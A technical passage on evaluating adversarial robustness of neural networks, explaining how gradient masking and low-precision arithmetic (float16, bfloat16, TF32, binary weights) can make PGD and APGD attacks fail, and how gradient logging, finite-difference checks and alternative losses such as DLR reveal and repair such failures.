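The units in a spiking network communicate by spikes, usually 0 or 1. A typical unit keeps a running total of its input over several time steps, loses part of it at each step, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Its output jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so the exact slope is zero almost everywhere, as with the rounding in quantised networks. To train such a network, programmers replace the exact slope with a surrogate gradient. The forward pass uses real spikes, and the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve. BPDA uses the same idea.

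The product over time is often short. For example, the spiking object detectors discussed below use at most five time steps. The greater risk is that the surrogate gives a finite slope that points the wrong way. According to *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025), evaluators commonly attack with the same surrogate used in training, which may be ineffective and make the network look safer than it is. The paper's evaluation runs each attack separately with several surrogates until one succeeds, and adds Square Attack, which needs no gradient.

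Checking the gradient's norm does not remove this doubt. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that an undefended spiking architecture, SEW-ResNet, was about as robust as several published defences. It attributes this to sparse input gradients, citing a theoretical result that attacks do more damage relative to random noise when the gradient has more nonzero entries. It also checks gradient norms to rule out masking, but a surrogate gradient with a reasonable norm can still point in a poor direction. The sign step also leaves pixels with zero gradient unchanged, so sparsity could make the attack fail as well as make the model robust.

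A stronger attack on a spiking object detector, which draws labelled boxes around objects in a picture, can look weaker by the standard accuracy score. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked four of these detectors at 8/255. On EMS-YOLO, ten steps of PGD reduced the score from 0.528 to 0.042 but removed only 29% of the detections, leaving confident boxes that were nearly all wrong. A hundred steps of APGD removed 89% of the detections, but the score was slightly higher than under PGD, at 0.056.

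A stronger optimiser that does less damage is a familiar sign of masked gradients. Kang and Baek argue against that explanation here, partly because the number of removed detections rose steadily with the number of PGD steps. The loss they used also supports their argument, because the attack minimised the detector's total confidence, and removing boxes does that directly. APGD was better at minimising total confidence, but that is not the same as lowering the accuracy score.

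## What changes when a model runs in 16 bits or fewer?

Most of the figures so far assume single precision (float32). Large models usually run in 16-bit formats, which take half the memory and are faster on modern graphics cards. An attack on such a model normally computes its gradient in the same format, so it reaches the limits of the arithmetic sooner. Some networks store each weight in a single bit, which causes a different problem.

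### Three shorter formats

Float16, or half precision, has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten bits for the digits after the leading 1. Bfloat16 has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven bits for the digits. TensorFloat-32 (TF32) has only 19 bits despite its name, with as many exponent bits as float32 and as many digit bits as float16. Nvidia's graphics cards use it inside matrix multiplications and convolutions, where they shorten the inputs to TF32, add up the products in float32 and return a float32 result.

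| Format | Exponent bits | Digit bits | Largest value | Smallest value with full precision | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.00098 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.000061 | 0.00098 |

In float16, multiplying 300 by 300 gives infinity, and any value with magnitude below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ becomes zero. A gradient that float32 stores easily can therefore vanish on its way back through the layers.

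Bfloat16 has almost the same range as float32, but it rounds coarsely. Suppose a pixel's gradient is the difference between two contributions, 1.003 and 1.000. Bfloat16 stores both as 1, so the difference is zero and the sign step doesn't change the pixel. Float16 gives about 0.0029, which has the right sign. TF32 rounds its inputs as coarsely as float16 but is easy to overlook because the results look like ordinary float32 numbers. PyTorch has allowed it by default for convolutions, so an attack described as single precision may have run partly in TF32.

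Yu and colleagues bound the relative rounding error in the leading term of the cross-entropy gradient by dividing the format's rounding error (2⁻¹⁰ for 16 bits, 2⁻²³ for 32 bits) by the size of the term. If the true class has a probability of 0.99 and the two logits' gradients differ by 1, the term is 0.01 and the bound is about 10% in 16 bits and 0.001% in 32 bits. The actual error is usually smaller. Rounding a probability near 0.99 to float16 changes it by at most 0.00024, or 2.4% of the 0.01 term, but in bfloat16 the change can be 0.002, or 20%.

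The image can also lose information. Near a pixel value of 0.6, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 apart, about one grey level in an 8-bit picture. A step of 2/255 still changes the pixel, but APGD keeps halving its step size, and a step smaller than half the gap leaves the pixel unchanged. If the code keeps the image in float32 and converts only the copy that goes into the model, small steps can add up until they change the model's input.

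Low precision also rounds the logits in the forward pass. Near 20, representable values are 0.125 apart in bfloat16 and about 0.016 apart in float16, so a useful step may leave the stored loss unchanged. APGD would count that as a lack of progress and might shorten its steps too early.

### Loss scaling

Many programs use mixed precision, which runs most layers in 16 bits but computes the softmax and the loss in float32. Small derivatives can still underflow once they enter the 16-bit layers. Training software deals with this by loss scaling:

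1. Compute the loss in float32 and multiply it by a large constant S, such as 65,536.
2. Backpropagate as usual. By the chain rule, every derivative is now S times as large.
3. Convert the gradient to float32 and divide it by S.
4. If any entry is infinite or NaN, skip the update and halve S.
5. After a long run of steps without such values, double S.

If a two-class model is right by a logit margin of 20, the derivative for the wrong class is 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, which float16 stores as zero. Multiplying the derivative by 65,536 first gives 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, which float16 stores with full precision. Dividing by 65,536 afterwards gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ again if the division happens in float32, but in float16 the result would underflow again.

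At a margin of 20, the true class's derivative is already zero before scaling, because it becomes zero in a float32 softmax once the margin passes 16.6. Multiplying it by 65,536 leaves it at zero, so scaling restores only the wrong class's half of the gradient. Recovering the other half requires changing the softmax calculation or its inputs, for example by dividing the logits by a constant.

Loss scaling doesn't help bfloat16 much. Bfloat16's range is already wide enough for most gradients, and multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so it doesn't add precision.

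The procedure was designed for training, where skipping an update loses only one batch out of thousands. In an attack, the step after a skipped update starts from the same image, so if S is fixed, the same overflow can recur until the iterations run out, and the image counts as robust.

The other habit is to use one scale for the whole batch. As an attack succeeds, the true class's derivative moves from near 0 towards −1. Multiplied by 65,536, a derivative of −1 is just beyond float16's range and becomes infinite. This doesn't matter for an image the attack has already broken, but a training-style check covers the whole batch, so that image can cancel the step for images the attack hasn't yet broken.

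### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text and generates a text answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a softmax over the whole vocabulary for each. The attack's loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the tokens in the correct answer. A token that the model predicts with near certainty contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and its contribution may round to zero. Less predictable tokens still contribute, so the gradient of a whole sentence is less likely to vanish completely than that of a single label. The same holds when an attack changes the text instead of the picture, because the loss has the same form.

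A large vocabulary makes float16 riskier, though. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.9999 and the remaining 0.0001 is spread evenly over 32,000 other tokens. Each gets about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which float16 rounds to zero, although it can store their total. This is an extreme case, because real models concentrate the remainder on a few plausible tokens. Converting the logits to float32 before the softmax keeps these small probabilities from being rounded to zero.

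Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, ran their evaluation entirely in single precision. They attacked the nine-billion-parameter model OpenFlamingo with 500 steps of APGD, the most their resources allowed. On 1,000 photographs, its caption score fell from 84.01 to 9.59 at a budget of 1/255 and to 1.69 at 4/255. The score measures similarity to captions written by people, and human captions assigned to the wrong photographs get about 3.

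In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) save time by starting their attacks in half precision. They first run APGD for 100 iterations in float16, several times with different correct captions or answers, and after each run they drop the images whose score has fallen below a threshold. They then use single precision for a similar attack on the remaining images and for additional targeted attacks on question-answering tasks. They say the higher-precision attacks are stronger but need more computation.

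Running the float16 attack first makes sense because it removes only the images on which it succeeds. If float16 spoils the gradient for an image and the attack fails, the image goes on to the better attack. One precaution is to check each altered image on the model at the precision being evaluated, since an image close to the boundary between two answers might fool the float16 version but not the float32 one.

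At 4/255, the whole sequence cut the caption score of LLaVA, another vision-language model, from 115.5 to 3.1 with the original image encoder and from 102.4 to 40.9 with an encoder trained to resist attacks. These results don't separate the effect of single precision from that of the earlier stages. Comparing the scores before and after the last stage wouldn't separate them either, because the surviving images also get more iterations, which strengthen the attack on their own. In a test by Schlarmann and Hein on 100 images at 1/255, the caption score was 19.39 after 100 steps and 7.49 after 5,000, all in the same precision. Isolating the effect of precision would require running the same attack from the same starting points in both formats.

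*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used float16 throughout and attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision with PGD on 500 questions about photographs.

| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
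| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

They conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision could be considered the more robust of the two because its accuracy fell less. However, the attack seems to have been failing on both models. Even at 255/255, where any picture is allowed, LLaVA answered half the questions correctly. Llama's accuracy rose between 8/255 and 128/255, but true robust accuracy cannot rise as the allowed perturbation grows. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same type of image encoder, on questions from the same dataset, and reduced its accuracy from 74.5% to 2.9% at 2/255 and to 0.0% at 4/255.

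Precision is probably not the main reason. The half-precision stage in *Robust CLIP* evidently breaks enough images to be worth running, and float16 is fine enough to represent the smallest step Fox and colleagues used. But their attack took only 5 to 30 steps, and its update formula includes the image and the question but not the correct answer, so the attack may have had a poor target. The scoring was also generous, since an answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer or was contained in one. They don't report checking the gradients or repeating the attack in float32, so we can't tell how much float16 contributed.

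### Networks with one-bit weights

A binarised network is the extreme case of quantisation, with only two levels, −1 and 1. If only the weights are binary, the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels is still well defined, and the attack can compute it in float32. If the activations are binary, the attack needs a surrogate gradient, as it does for spiking networks.

Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, tested both kinds by training several architectures on CIFAR-10 and attacking them with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, from either one random start or 20. They then repeated the single-start attack after multiplying the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction.

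| Network | Unaltered images | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts | PGD with rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, ordinary | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
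| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

Ordinary PGD alone makes binarised networks appear much more robust than ordinary ones. Two other results, which don't rely on the rescaled attack, are evidence against that. Adversarial images made on an ordinary network fooled the binary networks more often than PGD run directly on the binary networks did. The gradient-free Square Attack left the ResNet-18 with binary weights at 0.41% accuracy.

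Gupta and Ajanthan explain the failure by splitting the input gradient into two factors. The first is the predicted probabilities minus the label, which goes to zero when the model is very confident. The second is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the pixels. A binary weight can't be small, so the logits can change steeply. The Jacobian's average singular value, which measures how strongly it stretches a change in the input, was 35.3 for the ResNet-18 with binary weights and 8.09 for the ordinary one. Logits that change steeply easily become large enough to saturate the softmax.

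If the constant is too large, the softmax stays saturated. A constant close to zero evens out the probabilities, but it also shrinks the gradient again because it multiplies the Jacobian. The version shown in the table sets the constant to one over the average singular value, then keeps the true class's probability at least 0.01 below 1. A second version chooses a constant for each image by maximising the size of the loss's second derivatives, and it works about equally well.

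Their gradient measurements on 500 correctly classified images also show how an average can hide the fault. The mean length of the input gradient was similar for both networks, at 0.227 for the ResNet-18 with binary weights and 0.242 for the ordinary one. The researchers also measured the length after replacing every entry with its sign, which for 3,072 entries is about 55.4 if none is zero. The ordinary network reached that maximum, but the binary one averaged 43.9, so between 21% and 37% of all its gradient entries were exactly zero. The share is 21% if the zeros filled whole images and 37% if they were spread evenly. The first possibility would fit the share of images that PGD failed to break.

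For the ResNet-18 whose activations are also binary, the same measurement shows no zeros, yet rescaling still cut its accuracy from 8.57% to 0.03%. The sign step doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so rescaling must have changed the gradient's direction, either by restoring terms that rounding had removed or by giving the wrong classes different weights.

Another experiment on the network with binary weights suggests that rounding can affect an attack even when nothing underflows. Gupta and Ajanthan chose the constant to keep the wrong classes' total probability above a set minimum. Accuracy under PGD was 9.61% with a minimum of 10⁻¹⁵ and 0.04% with a minimum of 10⁻⁹. At 10⁻¹⁵, the float32 gradient is nonzero but lacks the true class's term. This may explain why some images survived the attack, though the experiment did not test this directly.

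Rescaling can also weaken an attack that was working. On an ordinary ResNet-18 trained to resist attacks, PGD reduced accuracy to 48.73%. When the logits were multiplied by 0.1, accuracy under attack was higher, at 61.27%. When they were multiplied by the constant derived from the singular values, it was 47.17%.

The findings do not extend to every compressed network. Gupta and Ajanthan expected networks with several bits per weight to have the same fault but tested only binary ones. They found no masking on ImageNet, where binary networks usually keep their first and last layers in floating point and use additional scaling factors, and ordinary PGD succeeded completely. This suggests the size of the logits causes the problem, rather than the number of bits per weight.

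## What should be measured before and during an attack?

The binary network in Gupta and Ajanthan's study had a normal average gradient length, even though at least a fifth of its gradient entries were zero. An evaluator can catch such a fault by recording a few numbers for every image at every step. This adds little computation because the attack already calculates the gradient.

### What to record

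The pseudocode below goes inside the attack's main loop.

```
for each step t:
    z = model(x)                   # logits, one row per image
    L = loss(z, y)                 # one value per image
    g = input gradient, exactly as the attack computes it
    x_next = attack_step(x, g)

    for each image i:
        a = abs(g[i]), converted to float64
        record for (i, t):
            nonfinite = number of NaN or infinite entries in g[i]
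            largest   = max(a)
            norm      = sqrt(sum(a * a))
            zeros     = share of entries of a that equal 0
            loss      = L[i]
            margin    = z[i, y[i]] - largest other logit of image i
            moved     = any(x_next[i] != x[i])
            badpixels = number of NaN or infinite values in x_next[i]
    x = x_next
```

The recorded gradient has to be the one the attack computes, with the attack's own loss, batch size and number format. A separate calculation on one image at a time might return a usable gradient even though the attack's gradient underflowed, for instance because the attack averages its loss over a large batch.

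Converting a gradient to float64 before squaring its entries keeps the norm from underflowing when the gradient is tiny. The conversion has to come after the attack has computed the gradient, since running the whole model in float64 could remove the fault under investigation.

Of these numbers, only the margin shows when a gradient is missing its true-class term. When the margin exceeds the float32 threshold of 16.6, a gradient without that term can still be finite and nonzero and move the image at every step.

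An image that doesn't move at the first step suggests a problem. An image that stops moving later may have reached a corner of the allowed region, where every pixel is at the edge of its range and the gradient points outwards. The count of bad pixels is needed because NaN is not equal to anything, including itself, so an image that has turned into NaN passes the "moved" test at every step.

Storing these eight numbers for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at each of 100 steps takes about 3 megabytes in single precision, whereas the full gradients would take about 1.2 gigabytes. Some libraries already support this kind of recording. SecML-Torch, for example, lets users attach trackers that store the loss and gradient size at each step of PGD.

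### Quantiles instead of means

Gradient norms can range over dozens of orders of magnitude, so a few large values dominate the mean. If ten images have a gradient norm of 100 and 990 have a gradient norm of 10⁻¹², the mean is 1, which looks normal, but the median is 10⁻¹².

A median can also miss a fault that affects a minority of images. Suppose an attack breaks 800 of 1,000 images, all with gradient norms near 0.5. Of the 200 survivors, 120 have norms near 0.1 and 80 have a gradient of exactly zero. The overall mean is 0.412, compared with 0.42 if all the survivors had norms near 0.1, and the median is 0.5 in both cases. The 25th percentile among the survivors alone is 0.

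It is therefore better to report the quantiles separately for broken and surviving images. On Lee and Chandrakasan's small CIFAR-10 network, the average gradient was about 60 times smaller where the attack had failed. The fairest comparison is at the first step, because the gradient usually grows once an attack starts to succeed.

A logarithmic scale suits these quantiles, but zero has no logarithm, and many plotting programs drop zeros without warning. Some quantile functions also ignore NaN values, while others return NaN if the data contain one. The quantiles should therefore appear alongside counts of the images with zero gradients and those with non-finite gradients.

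### Zeros that do no harm

Some zeros are correct and need no repair:

- An inactive ReLU unit blocks one path through the network, but a pixel normally affects the output through many others. The evaluator should therefore count zeros at the input, not inside the network.
- The model may ignore part of the input. Examples are a border that it crops away, padding at the end of a text, and pixels that a coarse first layer skips. The zeros then usually appear in the same positions for every image.
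- An attack limited to a small patch may set the gradient to zero everywhere else.
- Some losses become flat once the attack has succeeded. If the true class has fallen to third place, the numerator and denominator of the DLR loss are the same difference, so the loss is 1 whatever the exact logits are. The gradient is zero, but the model has already mislabelled the image.

The reading that calls for further work is a gradient of zero over the whole input while the model still classifies the image correctly.

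### Two checks before the attack

Pintor and colleagues propose six indicators of failure. An evaluator computes two of them before running the attack, and the other four concern the attack's search. In their experiments, they checked each of the two early indicators on ten images and reported the fault if at least one image was positive.

The indicator called "unavailable gradients" flags a zero norm or an error, so it can miss a NaN that raises no error. An implementation that tests "norm equals 0" will miss the NaN because that comparison is false for NaN, while one that tests "not (norm > 0)" will catch both zero and NaN. Infinity needs a separate test. Anyone using existing code for this indicator, including the version Pintor and colleagues published, should first try it on a function with a known NaN gradient, such as the square root of x² at x = 0.

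The indicator called "unstable predictions" measures how much the loss varies close to the image. It draws $s$ random neighbours from a small ℓ2 ball and computes

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right),$$

where $L_0$ is the loss at the image and $L_i$ the loss at neighbour $i$. Pintor and colleagues used 100 neighbours and a radius of 0.001, and set the indicator to 1 if $V$ was at least 10%. The aim is to find gradients that exist but are useless because the loss is random or very jagged.

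This formula can itself produce NaN because it divides by the loss. If float32 stores the loss of a confident prediction as exactly 0 and the neighbours' losses are also 0, the formula evaluates to 0/0. The comparison with 10% is then false, and the indicator stays at 0.

The small radius is also a problem in 16-bit formats. A change of length 0.001, spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 0.00002. Neighbouring float16 numbers near 0.6 are about 0.0005 apart, so rounding removes most of the change.

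In the experiments, the two indicators gave sensible results on well-understood cases. Neither was positive for an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one when each was attacked with 100 steps of PGD. The indicator for unavailable gradients was positive for defensive distillation and for a defence that uses JPEG compression. The indicator for unstable predictions was positive for a network with a deliberately jagged loss and for random image transformations.

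The two early indicators can miss gradients that are tiny but not exactly zero. One defence in the study had such small gradients that PGD without normalisation made little progress and left 77% robust accuracy, yet neither indicator was positive. With the normalised step and twice as many steps, robust accuracy was 1%. A log-scale plot of the gradient norms could have shown the problem before the attack.

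### How many images to check

Pintor and colleagues justify the small sample by arguing that attacking all the images would be useless if either fault were present. This argument holds when the fault affects nearly every image, as in their distilled network, but many faults affect only some. If a share $q$ of the images is faulty, a random sample of $n$ images contains none of them with probability $(1-q)^n$.

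| Share of images with the fault | Chance that a sample of 10 misses it | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

The ResNet-20 trained on the larger ballot dataset had a zero first gradient on 179 of 1,000 images. A check of ten random images would have found none of these about 14% of the time.

A sample of ten can still save time when the fault is widespread, since one faulty image is enough reason to stop and investigate. Finding none is only weak evidence that the fault is absent. Logging every image during the attack removes the need to sample. If that is impractical, sampling only from images that survive the attack makes the check more sensitive. For example, if 50 of 1,000 images are faulty and the attack breaks 800 of the healthy ones but none of the faulty ones, a quarter of the survivors are faulty.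 A random sample of ten survivors would then contain no faulty images only about 6% of the time.

The images used to check gradients should come from the data used to report robust accuracy. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, found that the mean gradient norm of an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 0.0680 on test images but only 0.0007 on training images. A gap like this would be expected if the network is more confident about its training images. Checking ten training images could therefore suggest a vanishing-gradient problem that is rare in the test set.

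### AutoAttack's warnings

AutoAttack has had automatic checks since September 2021, according to the copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms. They cover random outputs, models that return probabilities instead of logits, and defences that run their own optimisation at test time. AutoAttack also warns when the gradient-free Square Attack lowers robust accuracy below what the gradient attacks reached.

AutoAttack checks for zero gradients by summing the absolute values of each image's gradient entries. If any sum in the batch is exactly zero, it prints a warning with the number of such images. A NaN sum is not equal to zero, so a NaN gradient triggers no warning.

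The check examines only the gradient at the starting point of an APGD run, so it misses a gradient that vanishes later. The code runs it only for the DLR loss and its targeted version, not for cross-entropy, the loss most prone to underflow on a confident classifier. This matters less in the standard suite, because a targeted DLR attack follows the cross-entropy attack and retries the surviving images. But someone who runs only the cross-entropy attack from the package could get a robust accuracy of 100% and no warning.

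The DLR loss uses the logits directly, so large logits alone don't make its gradient vanish. A zero gradient more often comes from something inside the model, such as a rounding step. It can also occur when the model returns probabilities, because the gradient then has to pass through a saturated softmax. The separate check for probabilities helps distinguish these two causes.

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* calls the warning about randomness "easy-to-miss". Following the warning can also weaken the test, because the version of AutoAttack recommended for randomised defences contains only gradient attacks, which can fail when gradients are masked. An evaluator who uses that version should therefore run Square Attack as well.

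### Comparing the gradient with a measured slope

None of the records so far shows whether a finite, nonzero gradient is correct. A finite-difference check tests this by moving the image a small distance $h$ both ways along a direction $v$ of length 1 and measuring the change in the loss:

$$\frac{L(x + hv) - L(x - hv)}{2h} \approx v \cdot \nabla_x L.$$

The left side uses only forward passes, while the right side uses backpropagation. If the two sides clearly disagree, the attack's gradient does not match the loss it is supposed to increase, at least on the scale of $h$.

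A large $h$ causes error because the loss bends between the two points. But if $h$ is too small, the two losses are nearly equal, and subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error, which dividing by $2h$ magnifies. The table gives both errors for a loss just above 1 whose third derivative along $v$ is 1. The rounding figures are the worst case when only the final loss is rounded, and a deep network adds more rounding in its layers.

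| Step h | Error from curvature | Rounding error, float32 | Rounding error, float64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10⁻² | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The total error is smallest at a step size of about 0.006 in float32 and about 0.000007 in float64. The best step size varies with the model, so it makes sense to try several and look for a range where the measured slope hardly changes.

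PyTorch's gradcheck function performs such checks. In a copy of the source code hosted by Android, the default step is 10⁻⁶, and the computed and measured slopes may differ by up to 10⁻⁵ plus a thousandth of the measured slope. These defaults suit double precision, and the check will likely fail with less precise inputs, according to PyTorch. This is because the float32 rounding error alone can be thousands of times the fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵, as the last row of the table shows.

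The same defaults are too lenient for a confident classifier. Once a two-class model's margin exceeds about 11.5, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits are below 10⁻⁵ in magnitude. If the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels are about 1, a computed gradient of zero passes the check even in float64, where the true gradient is far from underflowing.

Removing the fixed tolerance doesn't help when the loss has fully saturated. At a margin of 120 in float32, the stored loss is 0 at both points, so the finite-difference slope is 0. Backpropagation also gives 0, so the two agree. The evaluator has to look at the logit margin to recognise this case. The evaluator can also run the finite-difference check on the margin itself, which keeps changing after the cross-entropy loss has become flat.

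If the saturation lies inside the network, the margin can be flat too. In *Zero gradients when trying to implement FGSM*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, the outputs of a tanh function in a user's network had rounded to exactly 1 and −1. The user noticed that small changes to the input then had no effect on the loss, so a finite-difference check would also have measured a slope of zero. Removing the tanh restored the gradient. An untrained copy of the network had returned normal gradients, so these checks should be run on the trained model.

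A disagreement between the finite-difference estimate and the computed gradient doesn't always mean a numerical fault. Finite differences can straddle a kink in a ReLU network, or a jump where an image is rounded to whole grey levels. In a randomised model, the two values can differ unless both forward passes and the backward pass use the same random draws. They are also expected to differ if the attack deliberately uses a surrogate gradient, as BPDA does.

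### An example from a defence's own evaluation

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) uses both gradient norms and finite differences to argue that its defence doesn't mask gradients. The defence puts a randomly chosen small filter in front of an image classifier. It trains the filters so that their gradients point in different directions, which makes it harder for an attacker to find one change that works against all of them.

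For a vision transformer classifying a subset of ImageNet, the median gradient norm was 1.67, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.44 and 5.72. For most images, the gradients neither vanished nor exploded, but the lowest 5% could include some zero gradients.

They also compared computed and measured slopes in ten random directions per image. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008 for steps of 10⁻², 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. They took these small values as evidence that the gradients were informative.

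The values are small in absolute terms, but the typical mismatch was at least as large as the slope being checked. The model's usual input has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. A random direction in a space that large is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the expected slope is about 1.67 divided by the square root of 150,528, which is 0.004. If the true gradient had about the same length as the computed one, replacing the computed gradient with zeros would have given a similar or smaller mismatch.

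Rounding doesn't fully explain this, since its effect should shrink by a factor of 100 between the smallest and the largest step, and the mismatch barely changed. The surrogate may be the reason, because Guesmi and Shafique's check used BPDA, which ignores the filters in the backward pass, while the measured slope included them. In their attacks on the same classifier, PGD with this surrogate was weaker, leaving 64.17% robust accuracy, compared with 56.74% for PGD that differentiated through the filters.

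Choosing $v$ along the computed gradient would be a better test. The measured slope should then equal the gradient's norm, about 1.67 here, so a mismatch of 0.005 would be an error of only 0.3%. Guesmi and Shafique tested their own defence, and their published figures do not show whether its gradients are masked.

### Scores for the gradient's direction

Gomes proposed five metrics for gradient masking that are cheaper than a full set of strong attacks:

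- Gradient norm is the mean ℓ2 norm of the input gradient.
- FGSM–PGD cosine similarity compares the change made by one sign step with the change made by ten steps of PGD. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
- Linearisation error is the relative error from predicting a logit after a perturbation with a straight line.
- PGD collinearity is the average cosine similarity between the perturbations at consecutive PGD steps.
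- Robustness information compares the gradient of a logit difference at the image with the same gradient at the nearby decision boundary.

Gomes tested these metrics on CIFAR-10 with 22 defended models and three undefended ones. Six of the defended models showed signs of masking under a set of attacks, mainly much higher accuracy under FGSM than under AutoAttack. The table gives the range of each metric on test images, with a budget of 8/255 for the metrics that use one.

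| Metric | Six masked models | Sixteen other defended models | Three undefended models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.021–0.742 | 0.008–0.052 | 0.068–0.254 |
| FGSM–PGD cosine similarity | 0.066–0.481 | 0.583–0.791 | 0.064–0.291 |
| Linearisation error | 2.01–11.28 | 0.09–1.11 | 3.85–5.35 |
| PGD collinearity | 0.057–0.309 | 0.433–0.680 | 0.038–0.169 |
| Robustness information | 0.135–0.794 | 0.505–0.909 | 0.336–0.782 |

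Gomes recommends measuring cosine similarity and PGD collinearity. Both separate the masked models from the other defended models without overlap, as does the linearisation error at this budget. For the gradient norm and robustness information, the two groups' values overlap.

The separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labels came partly from comparing FGSM with stronger attacks, and the cosine similarity also compares FGSM with a stronger attack. The paper is also an unreviewed draft that still contains the author's notes about doubtful passages. The metrics don't distinguish a masked model from one with no defence. An undefended ResNet-18 had a cosine similarity of 0.064, and a model with some of the worst masking had 0.067. PGD reduced both models to 0% accuracy, so its result doesn't distinguish them either.

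These metrics can even be misleading when the fault is numerical. The masked models in the study tended to have larger gradients than the other defended models, so their problem was misleading gradient directions, not underflow. If the gradient is zero and PGD starts from a random point, the perturbation never changes, so its collinearity is 1, the best possible score. Without a random start, the perturbation is zero and the cosine is 0/0.

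A similar problem affects the check described in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which runs before the compute-intensive attacks and uses the first-order stationarity condition. In its usual form, this quantity uses the current gradient to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the perturbation budget. It approaches zero as an attack converges, but it is also zero when the gradient has underflowed, so the check can't distinguish the two cases unless it also counts zero gradients.

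Talluri reports that the check was right about gradient masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. This is one researcher's evaluation of his own software, and the figure doesn't cover masked models that the check failed to flag.

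## How is a faulty attack repaired, and how much robustness then disappears?

The right repair depends on where the gradient fails. If an operation inside the model has no useful gradient, the attack needs a surrogate such as BPDA. If small values vanish during backpropagation through 16-bit layers, loss scaling can protect them. Neither repair helps when rounding in the softmax has already removed part of the gradient. The attack then needs a different loss or rescaled logits. Dividing every logit by one constant can work, but the evaluator has to choose the constant for each model, and a value that suits a confident prediction may be wrong for an image near the decision boundary.

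### The logit loss

Carlini and Wagner's logit loss leaves out the softmax altogether:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

The logit loss is the negative of the logit margin, so it is positive when the model mislabels the image. Its gradient is the runner-up logit's gradient minus the true logit's, and neither is multiplied by a probability. At a margin of 120, cross-entropy in float32 gives a gradient of zero, while the logit loss gives a gradient of ordinary size.

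The drawback is that each step accounts for only one wrong class. Suppose the model ranks "cat" second and "horse" a close third for a picture of a dog. The attack raises the cat logit until horse overtakes it, then switches to horse and may undo some of its progress. It can also keep pushing towards cat when a lower-ranked class would be easier to reach.

The loss also depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Very large logits cause a milder problem in 16-bit formats. Float16 values near 20,000 are 16 apart, so a useful attack step may leave the stored loss unchanged.

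Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With APGD, the average robust accuracy was 54.00% for cross-entropy, 49.46% for the logit loss and 48.53% for the DLR loss. The last two averages are close, but on individual models the logit loss did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better.

### The DLR loss

The DLR loss divides the same difference by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$:

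$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Multiplying every logit by 1,000 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 1,000, so the loss stays the same. For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0.

The ballot study dropped the division because a two-class model has no third logit. The targeted version, which aims at one chosen wrong class $t$, needs four logits because its denominator uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest. Its numerator is $z_y - z_t$. With the original denominator, a target in third place would make the numerator and denominator equal, and the loss would be −1 whatever the attack did.

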